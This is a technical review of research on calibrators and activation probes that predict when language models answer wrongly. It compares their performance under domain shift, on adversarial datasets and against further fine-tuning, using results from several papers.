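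In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes of model activations with classifiers that used only the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B added 2.4 points of accuracy over the best such classifier, a gain within the variation between data splits. But on balanced samples from two other question sets, the activations of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points. How much activations add depends heavily on the model and the questions, so a developer has to measure it.

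There is also evidence that probes generalize beyond the dataset they were trained on. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using activations from before the model began its answer. The probes also predicted whether the model would correctly answer other kinds of knowledge question.

A probe can do well alone and still add little to cheaper features. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this directly. They first combined the prompt, the answer's text and form, its probabilities and its agreement with repeated samples, and then added activations. The two tasks were multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and recalling the catalogue numbers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses:

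| Task and model | Activations only | Other features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

On the recall task, activations alone had an AUROC above 0.9 but added at most 0.004 to the other features. The label there depended on whether a number existed in the catalogue, which was almost fully predictable from the number itself. On multiple choice, activations added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full explanation to the other features, the gain from activations fell to 0.039, because the text already contained part of the information the activations had supplied.

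### Question difficulty or the answer itself?

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that solved logic puzzles. A probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. On another 1,164 questions, however, token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

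But when one answer to a question was right and another was wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had therefore learned something about how a particular attempt was going. The test used only 73 pairs, and the same comparison was inconclusive on school mathematics problems and on a second version of the model.

A fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as Kirin's probe, so a developer without access to activations may not lose much. But Liu and colleagues' text-only classifiers, which came close to their activation-based detector on familiar datasets, fell well behind it on new ones. Some calibrators read the whole answer, as the correctness models of Xiao and colleagues do, while *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) used features that show which words influenced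 the base model's prediction.

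## Does the calibrator still work on questions from a new domain?

Users ask questions that the developer didn't plan for, and the calibrator's training data may contain nothing like them. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called domain shift. Under domain shift, the base model makes more mistakes, and the calibrator has to detect them after being trained on mistakes of a different kind.

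Kamath and colleagues designed their experiment to test a calibrator on questions from a new domain. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, then added five datasets in which the answer is also a piece of a supplied passage: NewsQA (news articles), TriviaQA and SearchQA (trivia questions with snippets from web pages), HotpotQA, and Natural Questions. In each run, one of the five was the known domain, which the developer could use, and another was the unknown domain, which appeared only in the test. That gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs.

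For each pair, they trained the seven-feature random forest on 1,600 SQuAD examples and 1,600 from the known domain. The test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from the unknown domain. They also trained a calibrator on 3,200 SQuAD examples, to separate the effect of outside data from the effect of more data. These are the averages over all pairs, with the area under the risk-coverage curve multiplied by 100:

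| Confidence score | Area (lower is better) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and known domain | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator trained with outside data answers about 630 more of the 8,000 questions than MaxProb does. Training the calibrator on SQuAD data alone gives more than two thirds of that gain. Adding data from the known domain raises the share of questions answered by another 2.4 percentage points, even though that domain differs from the one in the test. The calibrator still falls far short of perfect ranking, especially at 90% accuracy.

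### Why one threshold can't serve both kinds of question

MaxProb is lower on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. With a threshold of 0.6, the system gives answers to unfamiliar questions that score just above the threshold and have about a 45% chance of being right, while it withholds answers to SQuAD questions that score just below it and have a nearly 80% chance. Swapping 100 of the first group for 100 of the second would add about 35 right answers at the same coverage. Moving the threshold can't make this swap, because lowering it lets in more answers of both kinds and raising it removes both.

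The calibrator can make the exchange because its features, passage length in particular, partly reveal where a question comes from. Kamath and colleagues report what share of the answered questions came from each source at 80% accuracy. Multiplying those shares by the coverage gives approximate counts:

| Confidence score | SQuAD questions answered, of 4,000 | Accuracy | Unfamiliar questions answered, of 4,000 | Accuracy |
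|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 2,380 | 92.5% | 1,480 | 58.0% |
| Calibrator | 3,030 | 89.1% | 1,450 | 59.6% |

With the calibrator, the model answers about as many unfamiliar questions as it does with MaxProb, and its answers to them are right only slightly more often. Nearly all of the additional questions it answers are from SQuAD, so the calibrator helps on a mixture of questions mainly by letting the model answer more of the familiar ones.

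The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb almost disappeared when all the questions came from one source, because it could no longer gain by choosing to answer familiar questions in place of unfamiliar ones. MaxProb was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but overconfidence that affects all the answers alike doesn't change their ranking.

*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* found a similar pattern with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. It measured the area under a curve of answer quality against coverage, giving answers partial credit for overlapping words. Higher scores are better. When HotpotQA was the known domain and the test mixed SQuAD and TriviaQA, the seven-feature calibrator raised the score from 88.7 to 91.4. When the whole test came from TriviaQA, a calibrator trained on HotpotQA raised the score only from 76.7 to 77.0.

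A system that answered every SQuAD question and no others would have 50% coverage at 81% accuracy, slightly better than MaxProb. But it would need to know the source of every question, and the classifier that guessed the source from the seven features reached only 37.9% coverage at 80% accuracy. The system would also lose every right answer outside SQuAD, where the base model's accuracy ranged from 18% on SearchQA to 48% on TriviaQA. And it couldn't reach 90% accuracy, while the calibrator can answer 29.4% of the questions at 90% accuracy.

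### Which outside data help?

The calibrator beat MaxProb on all 20 pairs of known and unknown domains, and by a larger margin when the two domains were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other the most. NewsQA, the only other dataset whose passages don't come from Wikipedia, also helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because its questions require combining several facts.

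A shift can occur even within one dataset. Kamath found that the base model was right on 60.0% of HotpotQA's training questions but only 44.8% of its validation questions. The validation questions are all in the dataset's "hard" category. A calibrator trained on the full training set could have learned to expect too many right answers, so Kamath used only the hard training questions.

Kamath and colleagues read 100 correct answers that the system had withheld on TriviaQA, with NewsQA as the known domain, to see where the calibrator was too cautious. In 45% of them, the passage used different names for the same thing, far apart in the text. For example, one passage named Michelin and much later called it "the tire company". Neither SQuAD nor NewsQA has such long chains of reference, so the calibrator could not have learned that the base model could follow them. In another 25%, the passage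 didn't contain enough evidence for the answer, so low confidence was reasonable even though the answer was right.

On HotpotQA, 65% of the withheld right answers were the only plausible answer in the passage. For example, one question asked for a length, and the passage mentioned only one. The base model may have found such answers by matching the type of answer instead of following the facts, so the calibrator's low confidence was justified there too. Like the samples of overconfident errors, these answers came from the 1,000 most extreme cases.

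Recognizing questions that have no answer is a different problem from recognizing a new domain. Fine-tuning the base model on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions barely changed the calibrator's area, from 18.47 to 18.38. The calibrator was also poor at identifying these questions. When the system treated low confidence as a sign that a question had no answer, it scored 54.0% with the calibrator and 53.1% with MaxProb, compared with 48.9% for a trivial baseline. Unanswerable SQuAD questions look much like answerable ones, so features that help recognize an unfamiliar dataset don't help much here.

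### Is the outside data better spent on fine-tuning?

A developer with 2,000 labelled examples from a known domain could add them to the base model's fine-tuning data instead and keep using MaxProb. Kamath and colleagues compared the two options, with and without the 30 dropout runs per question. The third column subtracts the lowest possible area for each base model, leaving the part that better ranking could remove:

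| Method | Area | Area above the lowest possible | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, original base model | 20.54 | 10.90 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb after further fine-tuning | 19.61 | 10.78 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator | 18.47 | 8.83 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Dropout average after further fine-tuning | 17.72 | 8.89 | 59.6% | 30.4% |
| Calibrator with dropout features | 17.31 | 7.67 | 60.0% | 35.0% |

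Further fine-tuning raised coverage by 3.6 points, mostly by making the base model more accurate. It hardly improved the ranking, since the area in excess of the lowest possible value fell only from 10.90 to 10.78. The calibrator cut that excess area by 19% without changing the answers. Training the calibrator was also a better use of the data than further fine-tuning at every amount of known-domain data that Kamath and colleagues tried.

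The comparison slightly favors the calibrator, because it also used 2,000 held-out SQuAD examples. A base model already fine-tuned on SQuAD would probably have gained little from them.

With dropout, the two options are practically tied at 80% accuracy (59.6% and 60.0%). A developer who can run the model 30 times per question and needs only 80% accuracy can do without a calibrator. At 90% accuracy, the calibrator is still ahead by 4.6 points. A developer could also split the outside data between fine-tuning and calibration, but the paper gives no results for that.

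When the developer has examples from the test domain, fine-tuning the model on them and using MaxProb worked better than training a calibrator on them. The average area was 16.35 with fine-tuning and 17.87 with the calibrator (lower is better). Fine-tuning can correct wrong answers, which a calibrator can only withhold. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples raised the base model's accuracy on SearchQA from 18.0% to 59.8%. The gains were 12.1 points on Natural Questions, 8.7 on HotpotQA, 3.6 on NewsQA and 2.1 on TriviaQA. SearchQA's gain is larger than the other four combined, so the average result may depend heavily on that dataset.

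Tests with RoBERTa support this more cautious reading. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* used a small set of labelled examples from one new dataset, 500 in the main experiments, either to fine-tune the base model further or to train a calibrator. All the test questions came from a single dataset, and higher scores are better:

| Extra examples from | Tested on | MaxProb, no extra examples | Further fine-tuning | Seven-feature calibrator | Calibrator with explanation features |
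|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 77.9 |

Fine-tuning on HotpotQA greatly improved the system on HotpotQA but made it worse on TriviaQA. Both calibrators produced much smaller gains and almost no losses. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice if the developer can sample the target domain and fine-tuning improves accuracy there, but a calibrator is safer if the developer can't predict the domain.

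### When the ranking carries over but the threshold doesn't

More recent studies apply calibrators to large language models that answer from memory. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) kept a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fixed as the base model and trained an adapted copy as the calibrator, which read a question and a proposed answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, rescaled its scores using 500 more questions, and applied it unchanged to Natural Questions.

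The baseline was the base model's own estimate that its answer was true, rescaled on the same 500 questions. On TriviaQA, the calibrator raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. On Natural Questions, it raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787, an even larger gain. The ranking carried over well, but the scores were too high on the new dataset:

| Test questions | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given |
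|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | about 41% | 83.8% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 20.9% | 88.7% |
| Natural Questions | 0.65 | 14.7% | 54.3% |
| Natural Questions | 0.85 | 4.3% | 66.2% |

Accuracy is above the threshold in both rows for TriviaQA but below it in both rows for Natural Questions. It should be above the threshold, because every answer given has an estimated chance of being correct that exceeds it. To get 65% accuracy on Natural Questions, a user would have had to set the threshold at about 0.85 and would have received answers to only 4.3% of the questions.

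Terven and colleagues also measured the systems' usefulness. At a threshold of τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and abstaining scores zero, so answering is better than abstaining only if accuracy is above τ. Averaged over the two thresholds, the calibrator scored −0.012 on Natural Questions, which was better than the baseline's −0.031 but worse than the zero a system would score by never answering.

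Grading errors explain part of this failure. Terven and colleagues had a person check 150 outputs with help from a language model, and 40 that exact match had marked wrong were right, 19 of them on Natural Questions. Correcting only the checked outputs raised the score to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. The calibrator may do slightly better than never answering, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The test had only 500 questions, and at the higher threshold the system answered about 20 of them.

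A transferred threshold can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested thresholds with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. For two of its models, Qwen and Gemma, a threshold set on MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) rejected every answer on ARC (science questions). The study also reports that thresholds set on Natural Questions rejected every answer on TriviaQA. But thresholds set on labelled TriviaQA examples did the same, so the change of dataset alone can't explain that result.

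### When the values carry over better than the ranking

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, found nearly the opposite pattern after a larger change of subject. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that had been trained to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. They trained a small network on the model's internal activations to predict whether its solutions were correct, then tested the network on factual questions.

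The calibrator ranked answers better than the base model's token probabilities did on mathematics (AUROC of about 0.87 against 0.84), but worse on factual questions (0.65 to 0.67, depending on the training target, against 0.72). However, one version of the calibrator had a lower ECE on the factual questions, at 0.176 against 0.559 for the token probabilities. The base model answered 31% of these questions correctly, while the calibrator's average confidence was 35% and the average token probability was 87%.

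The calibrator's scores therefore reflected the base model's much lower reliability on factual questions, but didn't show which answers were wrong. The calibrator was more useful for judging how far to trust the system overall, while the token probabilities were better for choosing which answers to withhold. A developer can't assume that a calibrator will do either job well in a new domain, and needs some labelled examples from that domain to check both.

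### Do probes learn correctness or shortcuts?

A calibrator may fail on new questions because it learned a shortcut. If long answers to trivia questions are usually wrong, a probe can do well on trivia by measuring length, and then fail where good answers are long. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove shortcuts based on length and phrasing by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate:

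| Base model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Accurate |
| Right | False | Inaccurate |
| Wrong | True | Inaccurate |
| Wrong | False | Accurate |

They balanced the four cases, so right and wrong answers are each followed by an accurate word half the time. Neither length alone nor the added word alone now predicts the label.

A probe can still predict the new labels by combining the answer's length with the "True" or "False" that follows it. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 30% of long ones are. A probe could predict "accurate" for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and "inaccurate" otherwise. It would be right 70% of the time, as often as a probe that used length to predict ordinary correctness labels. The main probes in the study were small neural networks, which can learn combinations like this, so they could still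 have relied on length despite the new labels. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Performance on other datasets is better evidence. The probes trained only on TriviaQA, using answers from three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The tests used questions from HaluEval, a benchmark for made-up answers, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. These are the AUROCs, with ordinary correctness labels in the columns marked "binary":

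| Base model | TriviaQA, new labels | TriviaQA, binary | HaluEval, new labels | HaluEval, binary | PopQA, new labels | PopQA, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.687 | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.732 | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.585 |

For Gemma and Llama, the binary probes did better on TriviaQA and worse on both new datasets, as expected if the probes had relied on shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its binary probe was already much worse on TriviaQA.

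The new probes differed from the binary ones in more than their labels. They read activations at the added word, while the binary probes read them at the end of the answer. Their AUROCs also measure slightly different things, since the new probes rank pairs of an answer and a word while the binary probes rank answers. A binary probe that read activations at the added word would make a cleaner comparison. Bhandari and colleagues compare their probes only with other probes, so the results don't show whether the new probes would beat the base model's own probabilities.

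PopQA also has a marking problem. Its questions often contain ambiguous names, and the models sometimes asked which person was meant, which the marking rule counted as a wrong answer. Such requests made up 21.7% of Llama's responses and 15.6% of Qwen's, but at most 1.4% of any model's responses on TriviaQA. The probes had hardly seen them in training.

TriviaQA results were also a poor guide to which probe would transfer best. For Qwen, the simplest linear probe was barely better than chance on TriviaQA's validation questions, at 0.541, but reached 0.672 on PopQA, well above the neural network's 0.573. For Gemma, Bhandari and colleagues tested reducing the activations from 2,304 numbers to 64. The probe kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA.

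Other probes have transferred far worse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.33 on HaluEval. At 0.18, a probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one 82% of the time, so using it to decide when to abstain would be worse than abstaining at random. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset closer to TruthfulQA, the AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.76. The contrast between the two studies may partly reflect how they used HaluEval, since Bhandari and colleagues used only its questions and had the models write their own answers.

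### Training on more varied answers

Varied training data may make a calibrator less dependent on the peculiarities of one dataset, as the known domain did for Kamath and colleagues. Ni and colleagues got this variety from the base model itself, by training a second calibrator on answers the model had given at successive stages of its reinforcement learning, when it made different mistakes. With the same kind of network and the same number of answers, this raised AUROC on factual questions from 0.667 to 0.726, slightly above that of the token probabilities. The wider range of errors seems to have mattered more here than the fact that labels from older versions of a base model go out of date.

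*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) pooled answers from several language models and datasets, then mapped the calibrator's features for tasks it hadn't trained on to see whether they fell within the range of the training data. Many fell outside when the training data came from two models and five datasets, but the overlap was much better with three models and ten datasets. Overlap makes good transfer more plausible but can't guarantee it, because answers with the same features can differ in accuracy from one dataset to another, as BERT's answers with a MaxProb of 0.6 did.

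## Does it help across tasks and against misleading inputs?

Most of the evidence so far comes from question answering, and little of it involves inputs designed to cause mistakes. The 2022 comparison by Varshney and colleagues is broader, with 17 datasets covering question answering, inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and duplicate detection (whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing).

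Varshney and colleagues made six base models by fine-tuning BERT separately on six of the datasets. They tested each model on new examples from its own dataset and on other datasets for the same task. They also used adversarial datasets, which exploit known weaknesses of such models. For example, "flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo" contain the same words but mean different things. A model that relies on shared words will label them duplicates with high confidence.

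They trained three kinds of calibrator, always on held-out examples from the base model's own dataset:

- a random forest trained on binary correctness labels, using text lengths, the base model's probabilities and, for inference and duplicate detection, the predicted label
- the same kind of forest trained on the target graded by MaxProb
- a second BERT, fine-tuned to predict correctness from the full input text.

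These are the results for the first kind, as the area under the risk-coverage curve multiplied by 100 (lower is better):

| Base model's dataset | Same dataset: MaxProb | Calibrator | New domains: MaxProb | Calibrator | Adversarial: MaxProb | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 2.78 | 2.57 | 23.34 | 22.47 | 32.40 | 33.00 |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.47 | 5.16 | 16.48 | 14.16 | 28.39 | 29.57 |
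| DNLI (inference) | 7.36 | 3.88 | 53.59 | 52.35 | 51.85 | 52.91 |
| QQP (duplicates) | 2.00 | 2.04 | 31.72 | 31.09 | 60.90 | 61.22 |
| MRPC (duplicates) | 6.13 | 6.17 | 40.46 | 39.82 | 63.88 | 64.99 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 6.71 | 6.15 | 46.73 | 45.93 | 33.69 | 33.27 |

On the same dataset, the calibrator beat MaxProb for four of the six base models. The only large gain was on DNLI, where the predicted label helped. In new domains, it beat MaxProb in all six comparisons, but by an average of only 1.1 points, or about 3% of MaxProb's area. Varshney and colleagues call this improvement negligible, which is fair for most of the comparisons but not for the 2.3-point gain on MNLI.

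The small gains in new domains agree with Kamath and colleagues' finding that a calibrator helps most on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Varshney and colleagues scored each new dataset separately, so their calibrators could not improve their scores by rating familiar examples above unfamiliar ones.

On adversarial data, the calibrator did worse than MaxProb for five of the six base models. On the inference tasks, it was worse by an average of 0.95 points with binary labels and 1.27 with the graded target. SQuAD is the exception, but the paper doesn't specify which of its question-answering datasets it counts as adversarial, so that result is hard to interpret.

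These losses are small. It matters more that the calibrators did not help where the base models did worst. On adversarial data, MaxProb's area was above 60 for both duplicate detectors, compared with an expected area of 50 from guessing at random on every pair.

A calibrator trained on ordinary mistakes learns the signs of those mistakes, but an adversarial input may show none of them. On DNLI, "entailment" predictions were usually right, so the calibrator would learn to give them high confidence. HANS, one of the adversarial datasets, contains sentence pairs that share many words, which can lead the model to predict "entailment" wrongly. The calibrator could then raise its confidence in these wrong answers. Varshney and colleagues don't break down the adversarial results by label, so this explanation remains untested.

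No other method was best everywhere either. Averaging 30 dropout runs cut the QQP model's area in new domains from 31.72 to 23.61, a far larger reduction than any calibrator achieved there. But on adversarial data, it raised the area from 60.90 to 62.52. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to the individual runs all being inaccurate on such inputs, so that averaging them makes the confidence worse.

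### Why did the calibrator that read the text do worse?

The BERT calibrator had the most information about the input but usually gave the worst results. It did worse than MaxProb in 14 of 18 comparisons, often by a wide margin. On SQuAD's own questions, its area was 14.72, compared with 6.71 for MaxProb. Its only clear win was on DNLI's own examples, where its area was 5.46 and MaxProb's was 7.36.

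Varshney and colleagues suggest that a calibrator can't easily separate the inputs the base model gets right from those it gets wrong because their embeddings are too similar. Zhang and colleagues' plot of embeddings supports this, since right and wrong answers overlapped much more than different datasets did. But the text calibrator did learn something. If the base model was wrong on about 19% of SQuAD questions, as Kamath and colleagues' BERT was, a random ranking would have an area of about 19 and a perfect one about 1.9. The text calibrator would have closed about a quarter of that gap and MaxProb about 70%.

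Missing information probably explains much of the difference. The paper describes this calibrator as using the input text in place of the other features, which included the base model's probabilities and its answer or label. To judge an answer to an inference question, the calibrator would have to work out from the two sentences alone which label the base model had chosen and whether that label was right. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator also did worse than MaxProb when it was not given the probabilities.

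Having few errors to train on may also have hurt the BERT calibrator. BERT has over 100 million weights, so it can easily overfit to a few hundred mistakes, while a forest with a handful of features is less prone to this.

More recent work shows that a calibrator can learn a lot from text that includes the answer. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a calibrator that takes a question and a language model's answer as input. It ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an average AUROC of 0.726, so its scores didn't depend only on the question's difficulty. Adding or removing words such as "maybe" and "I think" barely changed its performance, so it wasn't just detecting hesitant wording. The 2022 result is therefore evidence against giving a calibrator only the input text, not against using text at all.

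### Using explanations as features

*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, by Ye and Durrett, reports a much better result on adversarial data. Their base model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SQuAD. They tested it on adversarial SQuAD, where each passage ends with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The base model's F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 92.2 on ordinary SQuAD to 68.0.

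Ye and Durrett's calibrator checks which words influenced the answer. It gets this information from LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, which needs the base model's outputs but not its weights:

1. Make about 2,000 copies of the input, each with a different set of words hidden.
2. Run the base model on every copy and record how strongly it still supports its original answer.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this support from which words were visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

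The formula has the form

support ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient φᵢ is the importance of word i, meaning roughly how much support the answer loses when that word disappears. It can be negative if the word counts against the answer.

Inputs contain different words, so a calibrator can't compare these coefficients directly from one question to the next. Ye and Durrett therefore added them up by part of speech:

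F(v) = Σ φᵢ, summed over the words i of type v

One such feature is the total importance of the proper nouns in the question. Suppose the question is "When did Marie Curie move to Paris?" The passage gives the year as 1891, and an added sentence says that Jane Smith moved to Oslo in 1920. The importance of the words in the question might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Words in the question | Base model answers 1891 | Base model answers 1920 |
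|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns: Marie, Curie, Paris | 0.08 + 0.22 + 0.12 = 0.42 | 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05 |
| Verbs: did, move | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 | 0.03 + 0.25 = 0.28 |
| Question word: When | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Both answers could have a MaxProb of 0.9, but the base model reached the wrong one by matching "when" and "move" while giving almost no weight to who moved and where. A calibrator can learn that answers with a low total for proper nouns are often wrong. This total was the most important feature of Ye and Durrett's calibrator on adversarial SQuAD.

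The full calibrator had 163 features: the seven from Kamath and colleagues, 78 describing the types of word in the input, and 78 sums of importance. Ye and Durrett trained a random forest on 500 examples from the target dataset and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They also tested a version without the importance sums, to check whether the types of word were enough. These are the results on adversarial SQuAD, where higher is better because the curve plots F1 against coverage:

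| Confidence score | Area under the coverage-F1 curve | F1 at 25% coverage | F1 at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Seven features | 76.8 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| Seven features and word types | 77.4 | 82.9 | 76.1 |
| All features, with LIME | 83.9 | 92.3 | 84.2 |

Ranking the answers at random would give an area of about 68, which is the base model's F1 on all the questions, and a perfect ranking would give at most about 94. MaxProb was only 3 points better than random, while the full calibrator was 16 points better. Most of the full calibrator's advantage over the seven features came from the importance sums, since the word types added only 0.6 points.

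On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the full calibrator improved on MaxProb by only 2.0 and 2.5 points. Most errors on these datasets don't come from one built-in trick, so no single sign of failure is likely to be as useful as the neglected proper nouns were.

The calibrator needs few labelled examples but a lot of computation. With 100 training examples, it still reached 78.7 on adversarial SQuAD. But LIME needs about 2,000 runs of the base model per question, or about 500 for the shorter inference inputs, which would be expensive for anyone paying per run.

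Someone with access to the model's internals can use explanations that take less compute. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) tested calibrators that used the base model's attention or its gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output. These calibrators did about as well as ones that used SHAP, a slow method closely related to LIME, and sometimes better.

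### Would fine-tuning have been better?

On adversarial SQuAD, Ye and Durrett's 500 examples were clearly more useful for fine-tuning the base model further than for training a calibrator. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 on all questions from 68.0 to 84.3, while the calibrator had to withhold half of the answers to reach a similar F1, 84.2. With MaxProb as its confidence score, the fine-tuned model's area under the curve was 92.7, compared with 83.9 for the calibrator.

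Fine-tuning also did better on HotpotQA, while the calibrator did slightly better on TriviaQA. Ye and Durrett designed the calibrator for people who can't change the base model, and the results are encouraging for that use. If the model can be changed, fine-tuning is the better use of 500 examples of a known attack.

They also applied a model trained on MNLI to two other tasks. One was MRPC, and the other was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model was little better than guessing on QNLI:

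| Method | QNLI accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 50.5% | 57.0% |
| Calibrator without explanations | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Calibrator with LIME | 75.0% | 73.6% |
| Further fine-tuning | 80.7% | 79.1% |

Each task has only two labels, so knowing that the base model is wrong also reveals the right answer. The calibrator had in effect learned the new task, and the explanations added only 1 or 2 points. Fine-tuning did better on both tasks.

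### Better features or examples of the attack?

Varshney and colleagues found no benefit on adversarial data, while Ye and Durrett found a large one. Ye and Durrett used richer features and, unlike Varshney and colleagues, trained their calibrator on examples of the attack. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps separate the effects of these two differences.

They trained some calibrators on about 800 examples from adversarial SQuAD and others on 6,000 ordinary questions from six datasets. Every calibrator then judged answers to other adversarial questions. The table gives the calibrators' accuracy:

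| Features | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath's features | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Kamath's features and input embedding | 53.8% | 61.4% |

A calibrator needs both features that reflect the attack and examples from which to learn what those features mean. With Kamath's features alone, training on examples of the attack made no difference to accuracy. Adding the input embedding helped little without those examples. Only the calibrator with both did clearly better, and it needed far fewer training examples than the one trained on ordinary questions. Its coverage at 80% accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 26.8% for a calibrator with the same features trained on ordinary questions.

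Both papers may overstate the gain from adversarial examples. Adversarial SQuAD contains several altered versions of some questions, so a random split can put one version in the training data and another in the test data. A calibrator could then do well partly by memorizing questions.

Ye and Durrett's results also suggest that good features aren't enough by themselves. On adversarial SQuAD, the LIME calibrator's area was 69.3 when trained on TriviaQA and 68.8 when trained on HotpotQA, both below MaxProb's 70.9. The calibrator trained on adversarial SQuAD also scored below MaxProb on ordinary datasets, by 3.8 points on TriviaQA and 4.3 on HotpotQA.

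One of their experiments seems to contradict this. They trained the calibrator on a mixture of SQuAD and TriviaQA and tested it on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial SQuAD questions. The training data contained no examples of the attack, yet the calibrator's area was 90.9, compared with 85.0 for MaxProb.

The calibrator may have done this mainly by telling ordinary questions from adversarial ones. A score that ranked every ordinary question above every adversarial one, but ordered each group at random, would have an area of about 88.5, because the base model's F1 was 92.2 on ordinary questions and 68.0 on adversarial ones. Some ability to rank answers within each group could account for the rest. If the calibrator does mainly separate the two groups, it would help by accepting more ordinary questions, as Kamath and colleagues' calibrator did, and would be of little use when every input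 is adversarial.

### How far does training on one trick carry over?

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, looked at evidence that contradicts itself. Their base model answered questions using 100 passages from Wikipedia. They wanted the calibrator to accept a right answer when the passages agreed, and to reject any single answer when the passages supported different ones. They created the conflicts in three ways:

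- **Replaced answers:** in half of the passages that gave the right answer, they replaced it with a random one of the same type.
- **Ambiguous questions:** they mixed passages that supported different readings of the question.
- **Different dates:** they mixed passages from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia.

They then trained a calibrator on each kind of conflict and tested it on all three. The table gives their accuracy scores in percent:

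| Calibrator trained on | Replaced answers | Ambiguous questions | Different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibrator (model's own confidence) | 28.2 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 12.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Replaced answers | 98.6 | 13.6 | 28.6 |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.2 | 87.9 | 79.8 |
| Different dates | 37.2 | 40.4 | 92.9 |
| All three conflicts | 98.2 | 54.5 | 72.6 |

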